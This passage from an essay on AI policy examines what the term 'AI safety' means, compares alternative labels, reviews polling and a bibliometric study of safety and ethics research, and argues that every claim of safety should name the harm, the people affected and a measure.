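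| AI notkilleveryoneism | Nobody could confuse it with content moderation | It sounds like a joke, and it leaves out a future in which people survive but lose control |
| AI alignment | Names a specific technical problem | Researchers disagree about whose aims or values a system should follow, and misuse needs other remedies |
| AI security | Appeals to governments that dislike "safety" | Leaves out harm without an attacker, such as a wrong dose |
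| Responsible AI | Has room for fairness and for who answers for harm | Describes how a company behaves, not how dangerous its product is |
| AI risk and reliability | Sounds neutral and encourages measurement | Doesn't specify the risk, and a reliable model can be more useful to a poisoner |

"AI notkilleveryoneism" began as a half-joking term on social media, and it is the only term on the list whose meaning would be very hard to stretch. The meaning of more respectable names can drift, as that of "safety" did. In 2022, ThomasW considered "alignment" already broken because OpenAI had presented InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, as progress on alignment, and he doubted that it reduced existential risk at all.

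Bristow and colleagues add that "alignment" can work as a euphemism, since someone who loses a job offer because of a biased program has suffered more than a "misalignment". They also object to calling bias a "near term" problem, because it will be around for a long time, and to calling loss of control a "long term" one, because it may do serious harm within a decade.

### What the public hears

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A campaign for "existential safety" might therefore attract fewer supporters than one for "AI safety", even if its name is clearer. But the experiment compared themes, so it doesn't show what people understand by either name.

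People may not even agree on what "AI" means. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. In an Ipsos poll, Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs. In a Pew poll, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. Second Raven attributes the gap to different ideas of what "AI" is, but the questions also differed, and someone can expect benefits and still be worried.

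A more useful survey would ask some people what they think a bill called the AI Safety Act does, and ask others about the same bill with "existential safety" or "security" in its title. If most people in the first group expected rules about children and chatbots, legislators would know that the title misleads voters when the law is about biological weapons.

### Has a shared word joined the fields?

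People who favour the broad term hope that it will bring researchers together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how far apart they are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They gave each paper a score:

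score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

Scores run from 0, for a paper purely about ethics, to 1, for a paper purely about safety. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp.

The 83.1% figure makes the division look sharper than it is, because it appears to leave out mixed authors, whose work included keywords from both fields. They made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own field. These percentages imply about 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every one between the two fields. That is 4.91 out of 5.91, or 83.1%, without counting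 any collaborations with mixed authors.

Even so, single-subject authors collaborate within their own field more than they would if they chose each other at random, in which case about half of their collaborations would stay within one field. Safety and ethics authors were also less likely than chance to be linked through co-authors. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

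Roytburg and Miller warn that cooperation depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps. When the camp labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general, with a few very prolific authors connecting everybody, whatever the subject.

None of this shows whether the word "safety" has helped, because the network combines all six years. A better test would compare collaboration before and after 2023, when governments began using the term much more broadly. The word has clearly brought people into the same meetings, though meetings are much easier to arrange than joint research. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes one such meeting, held in November 2023, between safety researchers and specialists in fairness,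 accountability, transparency and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller recommend tests that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly at the same time. Such tests could encourage the two camps to work together, provided that they give a separate result for each requirement. Roytburg and Miller also suggest exchanging tools. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, could help auditors find out why a program rejects certain job applicants. Ethics researchers, who have experience involving affected people in design, could help developers decide what values a model should follow. A shared problem and some funding matter more to such projects than a shared name.

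### Keeping the word and naming the harm

A more modest option is to keep "AI safety" as a general label but never to use "safe" without saying what the harm is, who might suffer it and how it was measured. This applies the standards bodies' advice about "safety helmets" to AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gave Albergotti similar advice: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." The institute's *AI Safety Index* now does something similar, keeping the broad title but grading current harms and existential safety separately.

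| Vague claim | Harm | People affected | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hospital's assistant is safe" | Wrong doses | Patients on the ward | Wrong doses that reach a patient in 100 days |
| "The chatbot is safe for teenagers" | Encouragement to self-harm | Users aged 13 to 17 | Harmful replies per 1,000 realistic conversations about self-harm |
| "The model is safe to release" | Help with making a pathogen | The general public | Whether expert attackers get useful help within 500 tries |
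| "Future models will be safe" | Loss of control | Everybody | No accepted measure yet |

With these details, the salesperson's argument no longer looks convincing, because the hospital would see that it has a test of whether the system refuses requests about pathogens but still needs a test of doses.

Headlines and the titles of laws are short, so they will often omit the extra words. A company can also give an accurate figure for whichever harm its product does best on. Buyers and regulators therefore need to decide, before they see the results, which harms they want to know about. A danger that hasn't been measured isn't necessarily small. If it were treated as small, loss of control would be passed over for harms that are easier to count, as the project against catastrophe was by the cautious funding committee.

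When a hospital lets an AI system allocate beds without telling patients, their complaint is that the hospital made the decision without them. "Unsafe" is the wrong word for that, even if the person using it names the harm and gives a measure.
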